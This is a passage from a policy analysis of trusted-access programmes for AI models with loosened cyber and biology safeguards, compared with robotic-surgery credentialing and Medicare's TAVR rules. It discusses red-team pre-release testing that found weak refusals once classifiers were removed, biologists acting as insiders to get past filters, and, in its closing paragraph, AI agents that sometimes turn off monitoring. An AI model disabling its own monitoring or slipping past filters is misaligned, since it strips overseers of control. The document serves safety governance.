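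Terms like these would give the software firm a strong reason to retire its shared key, even if nobody at OpenAI ever asked about it. They would motivate a company with little to lose less. A start-up with $200,000 in the bank couldn't pay a $1 million claim or a $20 million one, so the larger claim may not worry its owners much more. The duty to report misuse helps only if the customer notices it.

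OpenAI requires individual members to log in with a hardware passkey, a credential that is stored on a physical key and cannot be copied or extracted remotely. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, the key also checks that the site is genuine before it signs the user in. OpenAI originally set the start date at 1 September, then gave existing members until 1 October. A member who turns off the required security setting, or no longer has a qualifying key on the account, can lose access and would have to verify their identity again. Organizations follow a separate process, so an independent researcher with Blue access faces a stricter login rule than the onboarding guide sets for a company with the same access.

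OpenAI found a technical fault in its identity verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, and invited their owners to apply again.

As with Anthropic's programme, members can't use their access to serve customers. OpenAI has a separate programme for partners that build the models into their own products and services, including Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak approval doesn't exempt an organization from data retention. The organization has to arrange an exemption separately, and for GPT-6 Cyber it generally also needs a safety arrangement called Private Safety Processing.

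### Google and Microsoft

Google has a comparable scheme, the Fairwind Program, which gives governments and trusted partners limited access. Flynn (2026) introduced it in September in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Under Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, an organization may give access only to its internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams. It must track which employees have access and how they use it, and can't share or resell that access. Google also runs background checks on applicants' security history and ethical conduct, a rare attempt to use an organization's past record as evidence.

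Kovacs (2026) reported in October, in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, that Fairwind members were the first to get Gemini 4 Argon. Google doesn't limit all its strong models to vetted customers. In November it opened Gemini 4 Carbon to paying developers and businesses (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*).

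Microsoft mainly acts as a reseller in these cyber programmes. A customer that uses Claude through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, links its Azure subscription and then applies to Anthropic, which decides. Microsoft's own closest equivalent is the approval it has required for looser content filters.

### Attested, documented or enforced

Some requirements are much harder to fake than others. A customer can sign a statement that it has a control in place, or provide a document from a third party, such as an auditor or a public registry. The developer's platform can also enforce the control by blocking access without it.

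| Requirement | Programme | How it is proved | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business registration, identity documents | Anthropic, OpenAI | Third party | Identity |
| Listing in a sector registry | Anthropic, for critical infrastructure | Third party | Identity |
| Description of the intended work | Anthropic, OpenAI | Attested | Purpose |
| Accurate answers and notice of changes | OpenAI | Attested, with legal liability | Mostly identity and purpose |
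| Company devices, network controls, background checks | Anthropic, Red Team and above | Attested | Process |
| Approval of each test in advance | Anthropic, in-house and government red teams | Attested | Process and purpose |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 Type II report | Anthropic, as options for in-house red teams | Third party | Process |
| Testers' certifications, flaw credits | Anthropic, Red Team | Third party | Skill |
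| Staff access limited to security teams and tracked | Google | Attested | Process |
| Short-lived API keys, or none | Anthropic | Platform | Process |
| Limit on the number of users | Anthropic, Red Team and above | Platform | Process |
| Single sign-on for Red, approved addresses for GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | Platform settings | Process |
| Hardware passkey | OpenAI, individuals | Platform | Account security |

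Google's background checks don't fit this scheme well, because Google does the investigating itself. An annual report is also hard to classify. It is close to an attestation because the applicant writes it, but a listed company can face serious penalties for misleading its shareholders.

Attestation covers the widest range of requirements and takes the least effort. It works reasonably well for an honest organization that knows its own systems, since someone has to check that the statement is true before signing it. It also gives the developer clear grounds to remove access later if the statement proves false. It does little to stop a liar, or a manager who sincerely but wrongly believes that every laptop has malware protection. A third party's document is harder to fake, but it describes a past period and may cover a part of the company where the red team doesn't work.

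Enforcement by the platform avoids both weaknesses. Anthropic's customers divide their accounts into workspaces, each with its own users and settings. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that a workspace gets the looser filters only if it meets the programme's requirements, and that an administrator can see which requirements a workspace fails. The check continues after approval, and if a customer exceeds its limit on users, all its workspaces with access lose it until the number is back within the limit.

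The API key requirements for Red Team Access differ between the application and the set-up instructions. On the application, the organization attests that it replaces API keys at least every seven days, but in the set-up instructions Anthropic requires Red Team workspaces to have API keys turned off. An applicant that truthfully attested to weekly replacement could be approved and then find its workspace inactive, because in practice the platform applies the stricter rule.

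But a platform can enforce only what it can detect. It can count 75 accounts but may not detect that two colleagues share one. It also can't see whether the customer ran a background check, keeps a backup with another company, or has a supervisor who approves findings without reading them. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore enforce rules about logins and keys, and mostly take the customer's word for the rest.

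### A power company's red team

Suppose a power company's in-house red team of nine people wants a model that can write working exploits for the company's billing and customer systems, so the team can show managers which flaws are urgent. The team also hopes to test the grid's control software one day. The company holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and appears in its country's registry of critical infrastructure.

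The team's lead asks for the Red Team Access tier because Defense Access, which would suit most of the company's security staff, doesn't cover writing exploits. Anthropic accepts only one application per organization, so an administrator submits it from the company's Anthropic account, using a company email address. He gives the company's legal name, address and registration number and verifies his identity. These steps show who is applying, and the registry listing confirms that the company is a power company.

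The lead then describes the work to show its purpose. She gives the team's size and provides a redacted report from last year's test of the billing system. The report is evidence of the team's skill, but an attentive reviewer might also learn from it how the team limits its tests and who approves them.

Anthropic learns about the company's processes from three parts of the application. The ISO certificate shows that an outside auditor has looked at how the company manages information security. The lead confirms that a manager with authority over each system approves every test. The company also attests to the six Red Team controls. It might hesitate over the background checks if two of the nine testers joined from a contractor that did its own vetting. An honest company would find this out and check them again before signing, but the procedure probably wouldn't reveal whether a careless company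 had signed without doing so.

Within a few days the company probably has Defense Access, since Anthropic gives applicants any lower tier they qualify for while it considers them for the higher ones. Red Team approval comes some weeks later. The administrator creates a separate workspace, adds the nine testers and turns off API keys, and the workspace becomes active. The four people who administer the company's account also count as users, so together with the testers they fill 13 of the company's 75 places.

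The controls listed for the tier omit several of the routines that matter most for accidents. They don't require the company to keep backups out of an agent's reach, rehearse a response to a damaged system, or have someone read the logs, though the ISO certificate may reflect some of these. OpenAI recommends, but does not require as a condition of access, that its own customers run security work in isolated environments, away from sensitive live systems, and use a setting that reviews an agent's riskier actions before the agent takes them.

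Six months later the administrator adds 60 engineers from the security department to the workspace so they don't have to apply for anything. This breaks Anthropic's rules, which allow only members of the team named in the application. But the workspace now has 73 users, two below the limit, so the platform doesn't block access. Anthropic knows the team's lead and its approximate size, so it could notice the increase from nine people to 69 if somebody compared the figures. If the administrator had added three more people, the whole company would have lost access at once, and he would have had to find out why.

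When the team starts planning an attack on the grid's control software, the model refuses because that work falls under Specialized Access. The lead has to apply again, show that the company has authorized the tests, and explain what she can't currently do. Specialized Access has a limit of 25 users, and she has no date for when to expect an answer.

Meanwhile, a smaller utility nearby offers to pay the red team to test its billing system, and the team does the work in the same workspace. The utility has given written permission and the purpose is defensive, but it is now a customer, and the power company never applied to serve customers. An automated system flags one of the exploits, and a reviewer at Anthropic checks the retained records and finds the other utility's name throughout. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw the power company's access, and serving customers without approval is an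 explicit ground for removal.

With Daybreak, the power company could also lose its access, because OpenAI excludes security services for outside customers. Under the terms that applied in August, the company would probably have to reimburse OpenAI in full if an exploit brought down the smaller utility's billing system and the utility won damages from OpenAI.

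## Can a customer's governance stand in for the model's refusals?

OpenAI was already relying mostly on its choice of customers with GPT-5.6-Cyber, and it has said openly that it does so in biology. In June 2026 it released GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to a limited group of approved organizations. The model is a version of the general model GPT-5.5 with extra training for life sciences research, and OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's account of the model's abilities and risks, describes trusted access as the "primary safeguard".

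### What stays in the model

On the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI backs up the trained refusals with classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous content and can step in while the model is still writing its answer.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and it has GPT-5.5's refusals in cybersecurity. Classifiers help OpenAI find suspicious use afterwards, and the company can narrow or revoke a customer's access. But no automated monitor blocks answers in real time, so a virologist who asks why a protocol keeps failing gets an answer before any review. The model should refuse someone who asks outright for help with a weapon, but a person who wants one has good reason to ask the virologist's question instead.

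OpenAI removed these protections from GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which is, if anything, better at biology than GPT-5.5, the model that has them. OpenAI classed GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High capability in biology and chemistry, though below Critical. It equalled or beat GPT-5.5 on all of the company's tests of dangerous biological ability except virology troubleshooting, a subject on which OpenAI had not specifically trained it. On a separate test of help with real laboratory work, it scored 63.2% against GPT-5.5's 55.8%.

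### What moves to the institution

OpenAI has two main biology programmes, and their application pages show what the customer takes on. OpenAI's *Request access* covers GPT-Rosalind, the company's most capable family of models for biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers a separate programme, in which vetted organizations use the company's general models for biological work. The demands overlap a good deal:

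- Both programmes require a way to report misconduct. A technician who sees a colleague using the model for something odd should know whom to tell, and the second programme gives anonymous reporting as an example.
- Both require controls on insiders. For the general models, OpenAI's examples are regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and separation of duties, so that no one with special privileges can act alone.
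- A named person must be responsible for oversight. In the general-model programme, that person also has to watch for insider threats.
- For GPT-Rosalind, only people with a defined and approved need may have access. They get no more than the work requires, and the institution must remove them promptly when the need ends.
- Under the published terms for the general models, the customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual misuse or unauthorized access.

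An applicant for the general models warrants that it has these controls, under terms on false answers and reimbursement much like Daybreak's. An applicant for GPT-Rosalind certifies its answers and goes through an identity check. OpenAI then reviews the applicant's governance, but doesn't state in the criteria what evidence would be enough. "Clear misconduct reporting", for instance, could mean a staffed hotline or a page in the employee handbook.

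Even a well-intentioned institution can get routine administration wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* warns administrators that a user keeps a permission switched off in one role if another role still grants it. A laboratory manager could remove a departing postdoc from the GPT-Rosalind group, see "Off" on the screen, and leave him with access through a second group. A periodic access review would catch this if the reviewer checked each person's actual permissions as well as the list of groups.

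### How the programmes have changed

OpenAI launched the first GPT-Rosalind model in April and ended the research preview in September, when it opened the programme to eligible organizations worldwide. In between, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extended access to vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence and pandemic preparedness. A successor model followed in October with its own safety report, the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026).

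By late November GPT-Rosalind had two tiers. Research is for frontier work and includes the newest model. Discovery is for everyday tasks such as reading the literature, analysing data and planning experiments, and uses the 5.5 model with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. OpenAI reviews an organization again before moving it from Discovery to Research. Institutions that OpenAI trusts less can therefore still use GPT-Rosalind with more protections, so the exchange of safeguards for governance is no longer all-or-nothing.

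University laboratories have their own route to access. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access in October, and US laboratories can apply. The lead scientist applies for the laboratory and controls who can use the model. In a group of six, the same professor may approve the users, oversee them and use the model most. This is practical for a small laboratory, but it leaves little separation of duties.

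Anthropic has kept more of the protection in its software. When a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the system passes it to a model that is less capable in biology. According to IntuitionLabs, a software firm for the life sciences, an update in August cut these diversions by about 85%. In early September, IntuitionLabs described Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program as invite-only and meant for vetted researchers. Two months later, when it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said biomedical research organizations could apply to the program, so an invitation no longer seems to be required.

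Anthropic's requirements for a researcher's institution are less clear. In a call for grant applications on rare diseases, Anthropic said that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. These exemptions depend mainly on the project's purpose, while OpenAI's criteria focus much more on how the institution supervises its people.

### Know Your Scientist

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) gives the fullest treatment of the idea of making institutions answer for their researchers. It mainly covers biological design tools, which predict the shapes of proteins or propose new ones. A filter can compare a proposed sequence with those of known pathogens, but it will miss a dangerous design that resembles none of them, and no one can yet reliably predict whether a new protein will be harmful. The paper therefore proposes that developers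 assess whether they can trust the user, instead of relying only on judging the output.

The model for this is the law against money laundering. Banks must confirm who their customers are, turn away people on sanctions lists, and watch for transactions that don't fit a customer's business. A suspicious payment prompts an investigation, and it may turn out to be legitimate. Feldman and colleagues turn these duties into three tiers:

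1. A researcher applies through an institution, which confirms the person's identity, role and purpose. The company hosting the tool decides which institutions it trusts. It might look for a biosafety committee, federally funded research or a good compliance record, and it asks for more as the tool becomes riskier. Institutions can sponsor outsiders, but must answer for them.
2. The host screens what the tool produces and may hold a flagged design for review. If a scientist developing an influenza vaccine generates something like a viral protein, the reviewer lets the work continue. The same output from someone who said he was studying mitochondria leads to a closer look.
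3. The host watches each user's behaviour over time for patterns that don't match the declared research. A person, not a program, decides whether to suspend anyone.

A university that keeps vouching for problem users could lose access for all its staff. Hosts would also share lists of those they had excluded, so that a banned user couldn't move to another service. The proposal cites as a precedent the US Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with dangerous pathogens and toxins. The government decides which ones to control and runs security assessments of individuals, while registered institutions appoint a responsible official and manage day-to-day access.

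This is a good argument for adding governance to filters, but a weaker one for removing the filters. The second tier can hold an answer before the user receives it, which is the step OpenAI left out of GPT-Rosalind-5.5. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), likewise treats access control partly as a foundation for overseeing what people do with a tool.

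The precedents are also stricter than the proposal. Regulators can fine a bank that neglects its checks, whereas a careless university would mostly risk losing access to some software. Under the Select Agent Program, the government assesses each scientist, while GPT-Rosalind-5.5's customers choose their own users. Feldman and colleagues count it as an advantage that hosts would reduce their own exposure by passing the vetting to institutions, but this also gives hosts less reason to check how good the vetting is.

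### Does the exchange raise the risk?

The best reason to drop the filters is that they impede useful research. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for selected institutions that already have contracts with the company, acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. Independent tests suggest that the friction can be severe. For *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio repeatedly ran a 542-prompt benchmark on models from ten developers. One Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the benign prompts until early November, when its score jumped to 57%. Some of those prompts are close to riskier biology, so a typical scientist would probably meet fewer refusals. Still, a filter would also cause harm if it delayed a vaccine by a year.

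The jump also weakens the argument, as does Anthropic's 85% cut in diversions. If developers can make filters much less obstructive within months, they can improve bad filters instead of removing them.

A second argument for letting a customer's governance stand in for the model's refusals is that institutions have information that a filter lacks. A vaccine institute knows whether a scientist has a funded project and an approved protocol, and whether the materials she orders fit the work. Many institutions also already have biosafety committees, but these mainly review planned experiments and weren't set up to notice what someone types into a model.

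There is also a risk of counting existing oversight twice. Let *g*₀ be the share of misuse attempts that an institution prevents while the filters are on, *b* the share of the remaining attempts that the filters stop, and *g*₁ the share that the institution prevents once they are off. If oversight and filters work independently and every successful attempt does equal harm, the risk is no higher after the exchange when

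1 − *g*₁ ≤ (1 − *g*₀)(1 − *b*).

Suppose the vaccine institute already prevents half of all attempts and the filters would stop 80% of the rest. With both in place, 10% of attempts succeed. If the developer removes the filters and the institute changes nothing, 50% succeed, five times as many. To get back to 10%, the institute would have to prevent 90% of attempts. Its existing biosafety committee doesn't count toward that increase, because the original 50% already includes the committee's effect.

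The result is very different if the filters were poor to begin with. If they stop only 20% of the attempts that reach them, 40% of all attempts succeed with the filters on, and the institute need only raise the share it stops itself from 50% to 60% to do as well without them. That seems achievable. So the argument depends heavily on how well filters work against a trained biologist who knows how to make a harmful question look ordinary. Feldman and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that filters work well on new protein designs. A filter may do better on written requests for help with a known pathogen, where it doesn't have to predict what an unfamiliar molecule will do.

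Such a biologist is also the person institutional checks are most likely to admit. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins had died before any trial, and a National Research Council review later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from. If the department was right, the attacker had a respected employer, a legitimate purpose and authorized access. *Know Your Scientist* acknowledges that no access system fully solves the insider problem, and that a state could set up an institution as a front.

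The developer may also see less than it needs to. OpenAI says that how it reviews suspicious use depends on how the customer has deployed the model and what information is available. OpenAI may have the conversations but can't see the laboratory, and the institute may not read the conversations, so either could miss a pattern that someone with access to both would notice. The 24-hour deadline helps only after somebody becomes suspicious, which can take weeks, as it did at OpenAI after the Medicare breach.

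Most remedies come too late for the worst outcomes. PocketOS got its database back, but no one can recall a contagious pathogen. Revoking access prevents further questions, but the user keeps the answers already given. There is usually some time to act, because a design or protocol is harmless until someone carries it out in a laboratory, which may take weeks or months. A reviewer who reads a flagged conversation the next day could well prevent the harm, but might not if the review happens three months later. The system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 sets no deadline for the review.

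### Evidence that would settle it

A year without incidents would be weak evidence of safety. Even if the institutions noticed every incident, a clean year across a whole programme would show only, with 95% confidence, that the average rate is below about three serious incidents a year. That limit is far too high for something that could start an epidemic.

Tests before release are more useful, but they have to cover the version that customers receive. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the same underlying model under several sets of safeguards. The model refused every request for help in evading screening when the production safeguards were on, but an early variant rarely refused when the external classifiers were off. The classifiers had masked a weakness in the model's own refusals. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated variant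 that refused all the requests. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has no real-time blocking to compensate for such a weakness.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* says that special access often gets less scrutiny than ordinary release. It recommends that developers evaluate the biological risks of their trusted access programmes, set up incident reporting, and report how well their safeguards withstand misuse.

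A developer could also directly measure how much the filters and the customer's governance each contribute to safety. For the filters, it could run them silently on a restricted model, record what they would have blocked, and have specialists judge how many of those requests were dangerous. Real misuse should be rare, so the developer would also need biologists to act as insiders and try to get past the filters.

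The same people could test the institution. Suppose the vaccine institute's director and the developer secretly arrange for an approved scientist to make 20 suspicious series of requests over a year, then count how many the named lead or the developer's reviewers catch before anyone could have used the answers. If the lead and reviewers catch eight, the detection rate is 40%. Hiring checks and fear of being caught would prevent some real attempts, but they would have to prevent five out of every six for the institute to stop the 90% it needs to stop.

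## What does the credentialing of robotic surgery show?

American hospitals have long vouched for the surgeons who use one powerful and complicated tool, the surgical robot. The surgeon sits at a console and steers instruments that the robot holds inside the patient. The most widely used robot is the da Vinci, made by Intuitive Surgical. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it for some operations in 2000 and for prostate removal in 2001, according to the Washington Supreme Court's opinion in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (Owens, 2017). Intuitive trains surgeons to use the robot, and each hospital decides which of its own surgeons may operate with it.

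Hospitals call this decision privileging. Many people call it credentialing, which strictly means checking a clinician's qualifications. FDA clearance resembles capability gating because it covers the machine and is the same for every hospital. Privileging adds a judgement about the user, but it screens individual surgeons, while deployer gating screens organizations, so its lessons may not carry over to deployers. Medicare's conditions on hospitals that replace heart valves are a closer parallel.

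### From simulator to full privileges

Take a urologist who has removed prostates by open surgery for ten years and wants to use the robot. She must already have privileges for the conventional operation and a licence without restrictions. She also has to show at least 20 open and laparoscopic operations from the past year, with acceptable complication rates, under the typical requirements listed in *What credentials are required for robotic‐assisted surgery in reconstructive and functional urology?* (Laparoscopic surgery uses a camera and long instruments through small incisions.)

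She then takes the manufacturer's course, practises on a simulator and watches other surgeons' cases. Next, she operates on patients while a more experienced surgeon, the proctor, observes her and assesses her knowledge and skill. The hospital may give her provisional privileges before full ones. The gynaecologists' guidance *Flight plan for robotic surgery credentialing* (2014) advised new robotic surgeons to perform only simple procedures until they had the skill for harder ones. To keep her privileges, she usually has to perform a minimum number of robotic operations each year.

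Hospitals differ widely in how many robotic cases they require of surgeons. Among the written policies of 42 US hospitals, the requirement for initial privileges ranged from one to ten proctored cases, with an average of 3.24. Thirty-four of the policies covered keeping privileges, with annual minimums that ranged from one case to 15 and averaged about seven. Only 11 policies limited how long a surgeon could go between robotic cases. The Society of Urologic Robotic Surgeons recommends three to five proctored cases and then 20 to 24 operations a year, according to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*. The hospitals' average initial requirement was within the recommended range, but their average annual minimum was only about a third of the recommended number.

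### Do case counts measure skill?

Three proctored cases are far fewer than most estimates of how many a surgeon needs to learn robotic surgery. Experts in the *Taylor* trial said that a surgeon doesn't become confident with the da Vinci until after 150 to 250 procedures. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* reports that earlier laparoscopic experience, simulation and structured proctoring can shorten the learning curve from over 150 cases to as few as 12 to 15 for selected procedures. A single number for every surgeon will therefore be too high for some and too low for others.

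Surgeons' views on how much practice robotic surgery requires have changed more than the credentialing rules. *Credentialing and Patient Safety in Robotic Gynecologic Surgery* compares survey answers from 2013 and 2021. In both years, most attending physicians (fully qualified specialists) reported a requirement of one to five proctored cases, but the share who thought independence took more than 20 cases rose from 29% to 70%. The share of trainees who said their attendings lacked the skills to operate safely with the robot fell from 25% to 6%, though more years of practice could explain that drop as well as better credentialing could.

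A few operations without a serious mistake are weak evidence that a surgeon is competent. Suppose a new surgeon makes a serious mistake in one operation in ten. She would still have a 73% chance of completing three proctored cases without one (0.9³). The hospital would need to watch 29 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A good proctor also notices hesitation, clumsy handling and near misses, but a hospital that records only the number of cases loses most of this information.

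Nobody has shown that credentialing picks out the better surgeons. The *European Society of Coloproctology guideline on training in robotic colorectal surgery* (2024) states that there are no data linking credentialing to surgeons' performance or patients' outcomes. Some of it probably works anyway, since a surgeon who has never touched the console is surely more dangerous than one who has practised. The lack of data matters more for fine distinctions, such as whether to require three cases or six.

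Specialists have proposed measuring performance more directly. For *Expert Consensus Recommendations for Robotic Surgery Credentialing* (2022), a conference to which 28 experts were invited drew up 91 possible criteria. According to the European guideline, the experts wanted hospitals to consider complication rates, returns to the operating room and readmissions as well as annual volume, and to review videos of operations. *Correction: Procedural robotic surgery training* reports that about 80% of participants in a British consensus exercise thought robotic credentialing should include reassessment, and 88% agreed on a five-year interval. Most of the 42 hospitals' policies contained little about measured performance or outcomes.

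### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

On 9 September 2008, the urologist Scott Bildsten removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a da Vinci surgical robot at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State. Bildsten had performed the open operation 80 to 100 times over 15 years. He had done only two proctored cases with the robot, the minimum that Intuitive, its manufacturer, required in its training. Harrison had cleared him to use it based on those two cases. Of two other hospitals in the state, one required three proctored cases and the other required four.

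Taylor was Bildsten's first patient without a proctor. Intuitive advised surgeons to begin with simple cases and to avoid patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, or with earlier lower abdominal surgery. Taylor's index was 39, and he had undergone three such operations. Intuitive also warned that the patient should be tilted steeply head-down, but Bildsten did not position Taylor that way because of Taylor's weight. During the operation, Bildsten found a tear in the wall of the rectum, switched to open surgery and called in another surgeon to repair it. Taylor was left incontinent and unable to walk without help. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

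Taylor sued the surgeon, the surgeon's partner, their practice and the hospital, and later added Intuitive. The other defendants settled. A jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in its warnings to Bildsten, and the appeal concerned whether Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital.

Intuitive relied on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a manufacturer fulfils its duty to warn a patient by warning the doctor, who can explain the risks. Owens, writing for the court, held that the doctrine did not apply because the doctor is not an intermediary between the manufacturer and the hospital. The hospital bought the machine and decided who could use it, so it needed the warnings to design its credentialing. The court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial. It also held that strict liability applies to claims of inadequate warning, so the injured person need not prove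 the manufacturer was careless.

In *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn* (2017), Eric Miller, a lawyer at Perkins Coie, called the court's decision an unwarranted expansion of the state's product liability law. The Washington State Hospital Association also supported Intuitive, arguing that a hospital isn't in the best position to decide which procedure a patient should have. That is true, but a hospital can still decide that the first five cases a surgeon does alone must be easy.

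A warning to Harrison might not have saved Taylor. Bildsten had been told most of what mattered, and he went ahead with the surgery even though he knew Taylor was not an ideal candidate. With the same information, Harrison could have given its scheduling staff a simple rule, such as not booking patients over the weight limit for a surgeon's early solo cases. Someone other than the surgeon would then have had a reason to stop the booking. But a manufacturer's letter can't guarantee that a hospital will write such a rule or enforce it.

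Robotic surgery also shows how a supplier's minimum can become the customer's standard. Intuitive could require two proctored operations as part of its training, but it had no legal authority to require certification before selling a machine. An AI developer that hosts its own model can require certification before granting access. But if it sets a low minimum, many customers may reasonably take that as the developer's opinion of what is safe.

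### Medicare's rule for heart valves

Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has set conditions that whole hospitals must meet before it will pay them for transcatheter aortic valve replacement, or TAVR. (It is unrelated to the Australian scheme of the same name, whose portal an OpenAI agent entered.) In TAVR, doctors replace a narrowed heart valve through a thin tube, usually threaded up from an artery in the leg. Hospitals that don't meet the conditions may still perform TAVR, but because most patients are old, going without Medicare payment comes close to a ban.

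The rule of June 2019 appears in CMS's *National Coverage Analysis (NCA)* for the procedure. CMS is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the scheme. Its minimums for a hospital were:

| | To start a TAVR programme | To continue one |
|---|---|---|
| Aortic valve work | 20 procedures in the previous two years | 50 valve replacements a year, at least 20 of them TAVR, or 100 and 40 over two years |
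| Open heart operations | 50 in the previous year | No separate minimum |
| Procedures to open blocked heart arteries by catheter | 300 a year | 300 a year |
| Physicians with privileges | Two in cardiac surgery, one in interventional cardiology | The same |

A new team also had to qualify. Its surgeon had to have done at least 100 open heart operations, 25 of them involving the aortic valve. Its cardiologist had to have done 100 procedures on the heart's structure, or 30 a year on the heart's left side, and completed the device manufacturer's required training. A surgeon and a cardiologist each had to examine the patient in person and then take part in the procedure together.

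Hospitals also had to enter every TAVR patient in an audited national registry and follow each one for at least a year. The registry recorded deaths, strokes, kidney injuries, repeat procedures and several other outcomes. Including every patient stops a hospital from reporting only its successes and supplies the total number of procedures, which is needed to calculate a death rate.

Vemulapalli and colleagues used the registry to test whether volume matters in a 2019 *New England Journal of Medicine* paper, which covered procedures from 2015 to 2017 at 555 hospitals. For TAVR through the leg, they divided the hospitals into four groups by volume and adjusted for differences between patients. In the lowest-volume group, which averaged 27 procedures a year, 3.19% of patients died within 30 days, compared with 2.66% in the highest-volume group, which averaged 143.

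The difference of 0.53 percentage points means about one extra death per 190 patients. A hospital with 27 patients a year would see one extra death roughly every seven years, so neither its doctors nor an inspector could detect the difference from its own results. Volume is a crude proxy, but it is available in the first year. The link between volume and deaths doesn't prove that practice improves results, because good hospitals may also attract more patients. Some small hospitals also do very well despite the average.

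### The objection about access

Volume rules exclude some hospitals, which also hurts patients. Before the 2019 rule, three California physicians asked Medicare to reconsider its limits, arguing that they needlessly prevented lower-volume hospitals from offering TAVR as an alternative to open surgery, as Citeline's *CMS Is Taking Another Look At Its TAVR Coverage Rules* reported. The 2019 rule gave hospitals more flexibility and could increase the number able to provide TAVR, according to the American Hospital Association's *Medicare updates national coverage policy for heart procedure*.

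Delay can cancel the benefit of a better hospital. According to Money Talks News' *Medicare Just Reversed a 14-Year Rule* (2026), Medicare cites a large US study in which about 45% of patients with untreated severe disease died within four years. If they died at a steady rate, that is about 1.2% a month. Waiting an extra two weeks for a busy hospital could then raise a patient's risk of death by about as much as the hospital's lower death rate reduces it. The break-even wait is probably longer, since treatment wouldn't have prevented all of those deaths, but a wait of several months would be hard to justify on these figures.

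In June 2026 CMS proposed to remove the hospital volume minimums for TAVR. It would keep requirements for individual operators, citing evidence that the number of procedures they perform may be associated with outcomes, according to the American College of Cardiology's *CMS Proposes Updates to TAVR National Coverage Determination* (2026). The proposal would allow one operator to perform the procedure alone. Hospitals would still need on-site heart surgery, suitable intensive care and a continuing process for reviewing results, according to *Proposed TAVR NCD Released* (2026) from SCAI, a society of cardiologists who perform such procedures.

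The Heart Valve Disease Policy Task Force (2026), a group of clinicians and patient advocates, welcomed the end of hospital minimums. The proposal also no longer explicitly required hospitals to take part in a registry, and this change met more resistance. Nearly 68% of the members who answered SCAI's survey wanted to keep registry reporting. In a July letter, SCAI (2026) and two other heart societies asked CMS to keep the registry mandatory and to consider extra evidence requirements for hospitals new to TAVR. In CMS's *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) View Public Comments* (2026), one commenter pointed out that Medicare was about to cover a less well studied group of patients, which made tracking outcomes more important.

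CMS finalized its decision in September. According to Zenopa's *CMS Extends TAVR Medicare Coverage in Win for Edwards* (2026), the decision extended coverage to patients with severe disease but no symptoms, for whom hospitals must still collect evidence, and dropped the evidence requirement for patients with symptoms. The article doesn't cover the volume minimums, so the June proposal is still the better guide to Medicare's position on them. The proposal would replace a number that anyone can check with a judgement about a hospital's facilities and quality processes. That is reasonable for a mature procedure if hospitals keep reporting outcome data, but much riskier if the registry shrinks at the same time.

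### What AI developers could borrow

Bildsten's long experience of open surgery did not make him experienced with the robot. A power company's testers may likewise have certificates in breaking into systems but no practice in supervising an AI agent that does this work. Anthropic asks applicants for Red Team Access for evidence that they can break into systems. Hospitals typically ask surgeons for both surgical skill and training on the robot before granting robotic privileges. A developer could also require the people who will supervise the model to show that they can catch its mistakes.

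Proctoring would suit AI better than surgery in one respect, because a developer can plant errors in a copy of a system, whereas a proctor can't injure a patient to test a surgeon. Suppose the hospital network from earlier gets provisional access for its first ten assignments, all on a copy of its pump software. An experienced tester from another organization slips five false findings into the model's reports and watches the network's two supervisors work. If the supervisors miss such findings half the time, there is a 97% chance that they will miss at least one of the five (1 − 0.5⁵). Three sessions with nothing planted might reveal very little.

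The outside tester should also see who stops the agent when it tries to access a system it has no permission to use. A network that did badly could practise and try again, using the restricted model only in the copy in the meantime. Testing each applicant would take perhaps a few days of an expert's time, which is feasible for the dozens of organizations that want the most dangerous models but much harder for thousands.

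Renewal would also suit AI access, but a fixed five-year interval would be useless. Better triggers would be a new model, a connection to a new live system, the departure of the named person in charge, or a long gap in use. Only 11 of the 42 hospitals had a rule about gaps, but a developer could enforce one automatically by returning a dormant account to provisional access.

*Taylor* also suggests an easy improvement. A developer that learns its agents sometimes turn off monitoring should tell the officer who approves access at each deployer, rather than leave the warning in technical documents that only the engineers read. The decision interprets one state's product law and doesn't settle what an AI developer owes its customers, but its practical reasoning applies here.

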